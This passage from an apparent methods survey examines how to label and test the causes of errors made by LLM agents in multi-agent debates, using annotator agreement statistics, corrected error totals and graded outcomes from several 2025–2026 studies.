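| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Character encoding | 0.28 | 0.01–0.33 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Name format | 0.04 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Currency format | 0.04 | 0.00 |

When the categories did not have to match, F1 was 0.51 between humans and 0.39 to 0.44 between models and humans. For most of the rarest categories, F1 was near zero for both humans and models. But humans agreed more on character encoding errors than on the much more common grammar errors, perhaps because garbled characters are easy to recognise.

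When an error type is rare, incorrect uses of its label can also easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 wrong answers are overgeneralisations. A labeller that finds 80% of them but gives the label to 3% of the other answers will apply it correctly to 16 answers and incorrectly to about 29. A debate study should therefore have a person check every answer given a rare label.

### Unclear definitions and mistakes by the labeller

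If a person and a model disagree about a label, either the definition is too vague for anyone to apply consistently or the model is applying a clear definition badly. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small test to distinguish these causes. Two people who did not create the reference labels annotate a sample using the same instructions as the model. If they also make many mistakes, the task is probably ambiguous.

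Xu and colleagues tried this on four educational tasks, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on a student's sentence. Two graduate students labelled 40 items for each task. If humans make a given kind of error at rate $h$ and the model makes it at rate $m$, the method attributes this part of the model's error rate to the task:

$$e_{\text{task}} = \frac{h}{h+m}\,m$$

It attributes the rest to the model. If the human error rate is 20% and the model error rate is 30%, 12 of the model's 30 percentage points come from the task and 18 from the model.

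Better models and prompts reduced the errors attributed to the model but hardly changed those attributed to the task. Xu and colleagues take this as support for their method, but the result follows partly from the formula. If the model's error rate in the example falls from 30% to 20%, the part attributed to the task falls by two points and the part attributed to the model by eight. The formula still attributes half of the remaining errors to the model, even though it now makes no more errors than the humans. The formula also doesn't account for whether humans and the model made mistakes on the same items.

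The human test is useful even without the formula. Xu and colleagues recommend adding examples when labellers confuse neighbouring levels of a scale, and rewriting the definitions when they confuse levels that are far apart. That distinction does not apply to knowledge gap, misreading and overgeneralisation, because these labels have no order. Researchers can still check which pairs of labels the new human labellers confuse and clarify the boundary between those labels.

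In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and native speakers of 11 languages marked 179 solutions to mathematics problems. They agreed closely on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.93). They agreed little more than chance would predict (kappa 0.09) on whether the wrong solutions contained a specific error, noticing a necessary part of the problem and then dropping or misusing it.

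Despite that result, people could apply the definition fairly consistently. When a second group of native speakers labelled the wrong solutions, their kappa with the first group was 0.66 on the 121 solutions to which both groups gave a definite label.

The problem was mainly the model's prompt. Claude's definition also covered parts of the problem that the solver had invented, and the prompt asked it to look for several kinds of failure in every solution. The humans had a narrower definition, an example and a single yes-or-no question. When Beesetty gave Claude the humans' exact instructions, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the same 106 solutions. These figures exclude solutions that Claude or the second group marked "unclear". Both human groups saw the same example, so their agreement might be lower with a different example.

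### How labelling errors change the totals

Annotators who agree on most answers can still report different totals for an error type. In the study by Saxena and colleagues, three annotators agreed with one another on 87 to 92% of 127 model errors, but the share they attributed to a bad annotation or an ambiguous question ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%.

The rule for choosing one label when several apply can have a much larger effect. In Beesetty's study, with its original prompt, Claude found evidence of more than one error type in 50.1% of failures. A program then checked the types in a fixed order and kept the first match. On the same evidence, the share of failures labeled noticed-then-dropped ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on that order.

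Labelling mistakes can change which type of error appears most common. In the invented example below, misreadings are the most common error, but the labelling model tends to label other errors as knowledge gaps. The last three columns give the probability that the model assigns each label.

| True type | True share | Knowledge gap | Misreading | Overgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | 35% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
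| Misreading | 40% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Overgeneralisation | 25% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Reported share** | | **50%** | **30%** | **20%** |

The reported share of knowledge gaps is the sum of the true ones that the model recognises and the other errors that it mislabels:

$$0.35 \times 0.8 + 0.40 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.50$$

Knowledge gaps are five points less common than misreadings, but the labels make them appear to be the most common error type by 20 points. Only 56% of the answers labelled as knowledge gaps are labelled correctly.

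Adding questions narrows the confidence interval around the reported share of knowledge gaps but doesn't correct the error in that share. With 200 independent wrong answers, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 57%. With 2,000, it runs from about 48% to 52%. Both intervals exclude the true share of 35%, though the narrower one makes the larger study look more convincing.

The model in this example labels 64.5% of answers correctly, for a kappa of 0.46. A different model could have the same accuracy and distort the totals much less. If it labelled 64.5% of each type correctly and split its mistakes evenly between the other two labels, it would report 34% knowledge gaps, 36% misreadings and 29% overgeneralisations. These shares would be in the right order, but the differences between them would be too small. Overall agreement therefore doesn't show how far off the totals are, because that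 also depends on which labels the model confuses.

Mistakes in labelling can also shrink the measured differences between rounds, as judge errors do for accuracy. Suppose knowledge gaps fall from 35% to 25% of errors after a debate, and misreadings rise from 40% to 50%. With the original labelling model, the measured share of knowledge gaps would fall from 50% to 45% and that of misreadings would rise from 30% to 35%, so each measured change would be half the real one.

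### More consistent labels and corrected totals

The first remedy is to have two people independently label a random sample of the wrong answers. They should calculate their agreement before discussing disagreements, since discussion would make the definitions look clearer than they are. The agreed labels can then serve as the standard for testing the model.

A second model is a poor substitute for a second human annotator. In Beesetty's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the original prompt had a kappa of 0.33 with Claude but at most 0.09 with either group of humans. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that clarifying a marking scheme without using human labels made model judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

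Reading disagreements one by one can also reveal faulty questions. Beesetty found that the Bengali and Chinese translations of two problems omitted a clause needed to reach the reference answer. On 32 solutions to these problems, Claude with its original prompt assigned the noticed-then-dropped label 27 times, while the two human groups assigned it four and eight times. The solvers had mostly reasoned correctly from the faulty questions. Over the whole sample, Claude assigned the label 1.81 times as often as the first human group, but excluding the round of questions that contained these two problems, the ratio was 1.17.

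Another remedy is to use fewer categories. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, annotators' labels overlapped more on broad categories (0.82) than on detailed ones (0.73). In the invented example, merging knowledge gap with overgeneralisation would raise the share of correct labels from 64.5% to 78%. But the model would still assign the misreading label 30% of the time instead of 40%, and researchers could no longer tell whether agents lacked a fact or misapplied a rule. Merging two types is a good choice when neither people nor the model can tell them apart. If only the model confuses them, it is better to try a new prompt first.

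Studies should also report agreement separately for each label, most usefully as a table of counts with the human labels in the rows and the model's labels in the columns. The table shows which error types the model confuses and how many examples each estimate is based on. Researchers can also use it to correct the totals for each label.

In the example, the model gives the label "misreading" to 60% of true misreadings and 10% of all other errors. If $b$ is the true share of misreadings, then

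$$0.6b + 0.1(1-b) = 0.30$$

and $b$ is 0.40. The same calculation for overgeneralisation gives 25%, which leaves 35% for knowledge gaps. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction extended to three labels, and it recovers the true shares exactly because the example assumes that the model's error rates are known.

In practice, the error rates have to come from the human-labelled sample, and the correction is imprecise when the labelling model is this weak. Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen wrong answers and the model labels a very large number. Under the same assumptions as for accuracy, the 95% intervals for the share of misreadings would be roughly as follows.

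| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Solving the equation above | ±15 points |
| The 100 human labels alone | ±10 points |
| PPI++ | ±8 points |

The equation gives a worse estimate than ignoring the model. PPI++ does better, but the model's labels are worth only about 40 additional human ones. I would use the human labels for the main totals and the model's labels mainly to find examples, unless agreement on each label is much higher than it is here.

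These corrections all move the totals towards the human labellers' totals. If two labellers apply different standards, as Saxena and colleagues' annotators did, the corrected totals depend on whose labels the researcher uses. The totals from each labeller's original labels should therefore appear alongside the corrected ones.

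## Whether an error label names the cause of the error

Two labellers can agree on a label that is wrong about the cause. Suppose an agent answers "Mercury" to the Jupiter question and explains that "Mercury spins once every six hours". Under the labelling prompt, both labellers would call this a knowledge gap. But if the same agent correctly gives Mercury's rotation time as 59 days in 19 of 20 separate conversations, it has the fact but failed to use it here. Finding the cause takes further runs of the agent. Adding labellers would not expose the mistake, because they would all read the same text.

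### What written reasoning reveals

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning switched off to 26.2% with this filler. On a second set, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the model apparently used the extra length for computation that the words did not describe.

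The content of the reasoning also matters, since real reasoning helped more than filler of any length, and reasoning with a false fact was more likely to end in a false answer. A false statement such as "Mercury spins once every six hours" is therefore some evidence of what went wrong, though weak. It may be even weaker in a debate, because an agent that has adopted another agent's answer can write new reasons to defend it.

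### Facts that models hold but fail to recall

"Knowledge gap" is the label most likely to misname the cause of an error, because models often fail to give facts that they hold. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually reproduce it after reading the passage that leads up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. It counted a fact as known if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly. Two of these questions followed the order of the source and two reversed it. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

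GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed the test of knowing on 26–34% of them without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Models trained to reason used reasoning to recover 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts that they had not encoded.

The definitions make the gap between encoding and knowing look wide. One success out of two counts as encoding a fact, but "knowing" it requires answering all four questions correctly. Agents in a debate usually get a question in only one form, so they would fail to recall an encoded fact less often than these figures suggest. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which probably appears many times in models' training data.

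Labellers should not assume that an agent lacks a fact because the fact is obscure. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-read fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% from the least-read pages and 84.6% from the most-read. The label "knowledge gap" is more often correct for small models. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion version had failed to encode 23%.

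Some facts stay hidden however often a researcher asks. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to score each answer from the model's internal activity. Their measure of knowledge for one question is

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

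They calculated $K$ separately from the probe's scores and from the model's outputs, such as the probability of generating each answer. When asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. For this question, $K$ was 3/8 when calculated from generation probabilities and 8/8 when calculated from the probe's scores. Averaged over the three models, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than the best output-based $K$, though the difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

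On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. A researcher who assigned the label "knowledge gap" to every question the model never answered correctly could therefore be wrong about one time in six. The true rate may be lower, because a probe could favour the right answer based on partial knowledge, such as an author's likely nationality.

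Larger models may be more prone to this kind of error. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models gave many wrong answers while assigning substantial probability to the correct one, and that the rate rose with model size.

### Testing for a knowledge gap

The most direct test is to ask the agent for the missing fact in a new conversation, without the other agents' messages. For the Jupiter question, a researcher would ask how long Mercury and Jupiter each take to rotate once. The agent should be allowed to reason before answering. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they can by default, though telling them to think step by step can help.

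A single answer can't show whether a model has the knowledge a question requires, because a model that has it can still answer wrongly and a model that lacks it can guess correctly. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, collected six answers per question, one with the model's most likely wording and five with some randomness. They recorded missing knowledge if all six were wrong and strong knowledge if all six were right, and left out questions with mixed results.

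Six wrong answers are weak evidence of a gap. An agent that gives the correct answer 10% of the time, independently on each try, would still miss it in all six tries more than half the time:

$$0.9^6 = 0.53$$

Twenty tries would lower this to 12%. But repeating the Jupiter question creates the opposite problem, because an agent guessing at random among the eight planets would have a 93% chance of naming Jupiter at least once in 20 tries. Rotation times are better for this test because they are much harder to guess. A researcher should also require most of the replies to be right.

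The agent should also answer the questions with the debate transcript in its context. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly all six times and placed three other questions with wrong answers before each one. The models then got 11–24% of the questions wrong. An agent that gives the right rotation times without the transcript but the wrong ones after reading it does not have a knowledge gap, even if its text suggests one.

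Another test is to supply the fact and see whether the answer improves, though an improvement can have several explanations. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried a very small hint: they started the reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens.

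A hint can also give the answer away. A model that does not know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may guess Paris from the letter "P". Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct start of an answer with an incorrect start of the same type and similar probability, such as "L" for London. They used questions where the correct start was not among the model's own likely choices.

| Model | Answer changed after correct start | Answer changed after incorrect start | Correct start continued more confidently |
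|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models followed either hint, so a changed answer mainly shows that the model was uncertain. Their confidence is better evidence of knowledge, because a model with no relevant knowledge should prefer the correct start only about 50% of the time. However, the preference is modest and does not show whether a model knew the answer in any single case. The method would be useless for the Jupiter question, since no other planet begins with "J".

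A test that supplies facts needs a similar control. The researcher could give the agent a list of the rotation times of all eight planets, then the same list with the figures for Jupiter and Neptune swapped. If the agent answers Jupiter from the true list and Neptune from the false one, it is reading the answer off the list, so the test doesn't show what it knew. If it still answers Jupiter or objects to the false figures, it probably knew the fact.

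Reminders of known facts can also correct an answer. In 2026, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini had mentioned while reasoning and removed any statement that gave the answer away. They then gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by how many questions the model got right at least once in many tries. The model had produced those facts itself, so it did not lack them. The supply test is more informative when an agent has the relevant facts in front of it and still answers wrongly, because something other than a knowledge gap must then be at least partly responsible.

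### Testing for a misreading

If an agent misread the question, clearer wording should correct the answer. A researcher could replace "has the shortest day" with "turns once on its axis in the least time", and also test a second version, such as "has the briefest day", that changes the words but keeps the suspected ambiguity. If only the clearer version leads to Jupiter, the agent probably misunderstood "day". If both do, the original error may have been due to chance or to some other effect of the wording.

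Goloburda and colleagues provide a model for writing such questions. Each of their 539 sets contains versions of one question that have a single answer, several valid answers or too little context to answer. For a misreading test, people would have to confirm that the reference answer is still correct for every version.

Each version needs several tries. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons of overall performance, so harmless rewording should make little difference on average, but it can affect answers to individual questions. When Simhi and colleagues used a different prompt that asked for factual and precise answers, models got wrong 4–12% of the questions they had previously answered correctly all six times.

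The clearer wording also mentions rotation, which may remind the agent of the relevant facts. The researcher can avoid this by asking the agent to restate what "day" means in the question before it answers. If the agent replies "one trip round the Sun", that would support the misreading label. Asking afterwards is less useful, because the agent may choose a definition that makes its answer look right.

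### Testing for overgeneralisation

An agent that overgeneralises should make the same mistake wherever its rule fails. One of the Mercury answers relied on the rule that planets closer to the Sun move faster. To test whether the agent applies this rule to rotation, a researcher could ask it which planet rotates faster in each of the 28 pairs of planets.

The rule gives the right answer for only seven of the 28 pairs, such as Earth and Mars, and the wrong answer for the rest, such as Venus and Earth. An agent that always followed it would score 7, while random guessing would score about 14 and an agent that knew the rotation times would get nearly all of them right. The pattern of errors is therefore more informative than the number of errors on any one question. If the agent correctly answers the pairs where the rule fails, it may have added the rule afterwards to justify an answer it reached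 in another way.

### Testing the Mercury answer

The table gives the results to expect if the "Mercury" answer had a single, simple cause.

| Test | Knowledge gap | Misreading | Overgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how long Mercury and Jupiter take to turn once | Wrong or changing figures | 59 days and 9.9 hours | Could be either |
| Ask what "day" means in the question | One turn, or one cycle of day and night | One trip round the Sun | One turn, or one cycle of day and night |
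| Ask which planet turns once in the least time | Usually still wrong | Jupiter | Still Mercury |
| Compare all 28 pairs | About 14 right | Nearly all right | About 7 right |

The table does not include supplying all eight rotation times because doing so would probably correct the answer in every case. The list of times provides the missing facts, makes clear that the question is about rotation, and contradicts the rule.

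The remedy for the "could be either" entry depends on the cause. If the agent lacks the rotation times, a knowledge gap led to the overgeneralisation, and more facts would help. If it has them, it needs to check its rule against them.

### Misreadings that come from missing knowledge

Experts noticed a similar chain of causes in answers about scientific papers. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built a system that searched papers and used the model Mixtral 8x7B to answer questions about them. Domain experts wrote questions about their own papers, and the team sorted the errors in 68 answers into a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories. Ten more scientists then tested the schema. Eight of them reported misinterpreted questions before they saw it.

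One scientist asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", meaning normal use. The system acts only in a crash, and the model did not recognise that a crash cannot be normal use. The scientist concluded that the model needed background knowledge to understand the question. This error would be labelled a knowledge gap under LLMEval-Fair's priority order and a misreading under the labelling prompt. Martin-Boyle and colleagues allow several labels for the same answer, so both could be recorded, but not that the missing knowledge led to the misreading.

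The scientist's explanation is plausible, but it is based only on reading the answer. A simple test would be to add a sentence stating that a crash does not count as nominal operation and then ask the question again. If the model now understands the question, missing knowledge probably caused the misreading. If it makes the same mistake, the misreading has another cause.

The system also sometimes claimed that a paper lacked information it plainly contained. Readers can't tell from the answer whether the model overlooked the relevant passage or the search component never passed it on. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose an open system partly so that they could inspect each component and tell such cases apart. They left system failures off the scientists' checklist because identifying them requires technical knowledge of language models. Researchers running a debate study can make a similar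 check if they save the exact prompt each agent received in each round.

### Manufactured errors

Errors of a known type would be a convenient test of a labeller. In *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, Yang and Li (2026) had models write wrong solutions of five requested types: careless slips, knowledge gaps, misconceptions, choosing the wrong method, and "structural blindness", which means failing to see how the parts of a problem fit together. In most versions of the procedure, a second model rejected solutions that were correct or of the wrong type.

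The models often failed to produce the requested type. In a pilot with GPT-5, one of the two researchers found that 18 of 100 solutions did not match the type requested. With GPT-5 as the judge, the mismatch rate was 8%. The main experiment produced 2,700 solutions from 20 questions, and 50–71% were usable, depending on the models and procedure. One researcher judged all of them, knowing which type each was supposed to show. The requested type is therefore a reliable standard only if independent people confirm it.

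Knowledge gaps were the hardest to produce, with success rates from 0 to 35%. The model admitted ignorance or uncertainty in 424 responses, all of them to requests for a knowledge gap. Yang and Li counted these as failures because they wanted concrete wrong answers, although the researcher had accepted 376 of them as knowledge gaps. This suggests a problem for debates, where an agent that lacks a fact may say so and the judge may then mark the answer "not attempted", so the answer never gets an error label.

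More fundamentally, these errors can't validate labels as causes because the model received the correct final answer before it wrote the wrong solution in eight of the nine versions. If it then wrote a convincing knowledge gap, it was imitating an agent that lacked a fact. A labeller that chose "knowledge gap" would describe the text correctly but misidentify the cause. Yang and Li do not claim that their errors resemble students' natural errors, and they did not compare them with models' natural errors.

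Artificial errors can still expose a poor labeller, since one that misses an obvious artificial misreading is unlikely to recognise a subtle natural one. Success on artificial errors is weaker evidence of how well a labeller will handle natural ones. In Chirkova and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4o grouped artificial descriptions of errors far better than real failures.

A more useful test would introduce the cause of error deliberately. Agents could read a short description of an invented planetary system and answer questions about it. One version of the description would omit a rotation time, which creates a knowledge gap. Another would be complete, but its question would use "day" ambiguously. The labeller would try to identify the cause from the responses alone. Some agents would make mistakes even with a complete description and a clear question, so only errors beyond that baseline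 rate could be attributed to the introduced cause.

### Labels that guide repair

Researchers may not need to know the cause of an error if the label helps them choose a remedy. Suppose an agent writes that a day is one trip round the Sun, and the judge labels the error "misreading". Rewording the question could correct the answer whether the agent misunderstood the question or never learned the definition. On this view, the label describes the response and suggests a remedy, much as "fever" describes a patient's condition without naming the disease.

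This defence is reasonable, but it assumes that the label predicts which remedy works, and researchers can test that. Simhi and colleagues provide some evidence for labels based on repeated answers. They added an instruction to be factual and ignore any problems in the text, then counted how many wrong answers it corrected. It corrected 9–51% of the errors on questions that the model had previously answered correctly, but only 1–3% of the errors that they attributed to missing knowledge. Part of this difference comes from how they chose the groups, because the model had already answered the first group correctly under another prompt. Still, the label predicted which errors a change of prompt would rarely correct.

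Labels based only on a response's text need a separate test of whether they name the cause of the error. A researcher could take 200 wrong answers under each label and have the model answer again, with the missing facts supplied for a random half and the question reworded for the other half.

| Label | Corrected by facts | Corrected by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
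| Misreading | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

At these rates, choosing the remedy by label would correct 55% of the answers, while giving facts to every agent would correct 45%, so the labels help. But if facts corrected 55 of the 100 misreadings instead of 30, giving facts to every agent would correct 57.5%. The labels would then be no help in choosing a remedy, even though rewording would still work much better on misreadings than on knowledge gaps.

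The experiment also needs a group in which agents simply answer the same question again, since some errors disappear on a second try. It should include answers that were right the first time, because a remedy could spoil some of them. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a remedy corrects half of them, it gains 50 correct answers, but if it also spoils 6% of the 900 right ones, it loses 54.

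## What graded answers show about debates

Marking an agent's answers in two rounds shows whether it kept a correct answer, lost one, corrected a wrong one or stayed wrong. In the Jupiter debate, agent C loses a correct answer if it gives way to the others. If C persuades A instead, C keeps its answer, A corrects its own and B stays wrong.

Two of these outcomes determine the change in accuracy:

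$$\text{accuracy after} = \text{accuracy before} - \text{lost} + \text{recovered}$$

*HCP-MAD* (2026) reports all four for three methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The methods are an ordinary debate, a majority vote over independent answers, and the paper's own debate method, which combines different models.

| Share of responses | Ordinary debate | Majority vote | HCP-MAD |
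|---|---|---|---|
| Kept correct | 66.81% | 76.42% | 79.92% |
| Lost | 14.85% | 1.75% | 1.13% |
| Recovered | 6.11% | 3.93% | 6.38% |
| Stayed wrong | 12.23% | 17.90% | 12.57% |
| Accuracy before → after | 81.66% → 72.92% | 78.17% → 80.35% | 81.05% → 86.30% |

Ordinary debate lowered accuracy by almost nine points because it turned 18% of the answers that started correct into wrong ones. HCP-MAD did so with 1.4%. Both methods corrected about a third of the answers that started wrong.

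Whether losses outnumber recoveries also depends on where the agents start. If a debate recovers a share $r$ of wrong answers and loses a share $l$ of correct ones, it raises accuracy only when accuracy starts below

$$\frac{r}{r+l}$$

For the ordinary debate, this threshold is about 65%. If the two rates stayed the same, the debate would gain about eight points on questions where agents start at 50%. This estimate is optimistic, because fewer agents have a correct answer to pass on when questions are harder.

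A study also needs a rule for what counts as a change. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) counts only changes in correctness, so an agent that moves from one wrong answer to another, such as "Mercury" to "Saturn", has not flipped. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) leaves out any pair of rounds in which either answer is unreadable, so an agent that correctly answers "Jupiter" and then gives no readable answer is not counted as a loss.

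Comparing only the first and last rounds misses answers that go wrong and are later corrected. In *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), three agents voted after each of seven rounds. On six knowledge and reasoning datasets, 7 to 16% of discussions got worse at some point, and 19 to 45% of those later recovered. Of these 5,486 discussions, 411 declined and 286 improved.

### Agents that abandon correct answers

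Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three agents, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three datasets. In 21 of the 30 comparisons, the group was less accurate after debating than a vote on its first answers would have been. The table shows four of the groups.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
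| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One of each model | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

Many of the changes are no larger than their standard errors. Still, all ten groups declined on CommonsenseQA, while six of the ten improved on GSM8K.

The individual answers show that the groups declined because agents lost more correct answers than they recovered over all rounds. Some agents that kept a correct answer in the first revision gave it up in the second. An agent was most likely to drop a correct answer when no other agent shared it.

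Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social pressure, but question difficulty could produce the same pattern. When only one agent answers correctly, the question is often hard, and the agent may have guessed. Wynn and colleagues also promised agents a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not significantly reduce the losses and in many cases increased them. Laddha and colleagues found that judges that debate one another also abandon correct verdicts.

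### Changes that happen without other agents

An agent may change its answer simply because someone asks again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions when they reconsidered alone, and 51% when they read their peers' reasoning. The wording of the request also matters. On another dataset, agents changed 8.8% of their answers after a neutral instruction to answer again, and 16.7% after an instruction to reconsider.

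To isolate the effect of peers, the paper examines the 3,277 answers that agents had kept on reflection. When those agents saw their peers' answers without the reasoning, they switched to a peer's answer in 960 cases. Of these switches, 349 went from wrong to correct, 295 from correct to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

Recoveries outnumber losses here, the reverse of Wynn and colleagues' result. The surplus arises because more answers started out wrong than correct. Of the 3,277 answers, 1,466 started correct and 1,811 started wrong, and agents lost 20% of the correct ones and recovered 19% of the wrong ones. About half of the agents with wrong answers had no correct peer to copy. Among those that had one, 38% recovered. Some of this higher rate comes from differences in how many peers agreed with the agent at the start. After adjusting for this, the paper still finds that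 agents adopted correct answers 8.75 percentage points more often than they abandoned them.

Comparing a debate with answers written without interaction can also change who seems to be at fault. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), one or more of three agents read a false passage before debating. With one misinformed agent, debate did no better than a vote among three independent answers written with the same passages. With two or three, debate did up to 24 points better than the vote for two of the three models. A misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other dissenter, but it did more damage because it disagreed with its peers more often.

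Some losses in accuracy seem to come from the debate itself. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) examined 100 difficult arithmetic problems that a group of ten Ministral agents got right when each agent corrected itself alone but got wrong when they debated. At least one agent was correct in the first round of 96 of these debates, and most of the agents were correct in the first round of 56.

### Correct minorities in a large set of debates

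*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) has the largest collection of graded debates. The researchers ran 7,300 debates on eight datasets covering finance, medicine, ethics, programming and general knowledge. Each debate had three, five or seven agents, using open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and most debates could last up to five rounds. Of the 3,543 debates that ended in a wrong answer, 3,211 had gone beyond the first round.

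The next table compares the majority's first answer with the group's final answer. The last two rows cover debates in which a minority of agents started with the correct answer, and they overlap with the first four rows.

| Share of debates | All listed datasets | HotpotQA | Ethics | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right, final answer right | 35.04% | 36.42% | 58.25% | 6.82% |
| Majority right, final answer wrong | 3.62% | 4.83% | 12.25% | 0.38% |
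| Majority wrong, final answer right | 20.73% | 24.92% | 3.25% | 56.19% |
| Majority wrong, final answer wrong | 40.60% | 33.83% | 26.25% | 36.61% |
| Correct minority prevailed | 5.78% | 9.92% | 1.88% | 0.38% |
| Correct minority suppressed | 13.50% | 12.33% | 28.75% | 1.77% |

A correct minority prevailed in 30% of the debates that had one. Pitre and colleagues count the rest as suppression, though a vote on the first answers would also have overruled the correct minority. Compared with such a vote, debate did the clearest harm in the 3.62% of debates where a correct majority ended up wrong. On ethics questions that share was 12.25%, much larger than the gain from debate.

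A wrong majority gave way to a right answer in 20.73% of debates, but much of this apparent benefit may be an artefact. Groups recovered in this way with a correct minority present at the start in only 5.78% of debates, so most of the groups that recovered reached an answer that no agent had given at first. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, the first majority was right only 7.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Many first answers were probably missing or unreadable rather than wrong, as agents answered "UNKNOWN" or gave no answer at some point in 46% of debates.

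A correct minority prevailed 41% of the time in groups of three agents, but only 12% of the time in groups of seven. This is partly because a lone correct agent faces two opponents in a group of three and six in a group of seven.

Access to evidence had a much larger effect than group size. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. This is the study's most reliable result because it comes from the same questions under matched conditions and depends only on grades for the final answers. It does not show that the remaining half of the failures had another cause, or that every repaired failure came from missing knowledge, since a retrieved passage can also clear up a misreading.

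### Errors in successful and failed debates

Pitre and colleagues also labelled what went wrong, using a taxonomy of six broad categories and allowing several labels per debate. They found recovery failures in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4%. The first figure is high almost by definition, because a group that still answers wrongly after several rounds of discussion has failed to recover.

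A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Of these, 91.2% also contained at least one error.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| Consensus | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.8 |
| Recovery | 0.37 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| Coordination | 0.14 | 0.53 | 3.6 |
| Premature consensus (a type of consensus error) | 0.20 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
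| Persistent wrong framing (a type of recovery error) | 0.08 | 0.60 | 7.5 |

Persistent wrong framing means agents keep a flawed interpretation after someone has offered a better one. In the Jupiter debate, C might explain that "day" refers to rotation, but A and B keep comparing the lengths of years.

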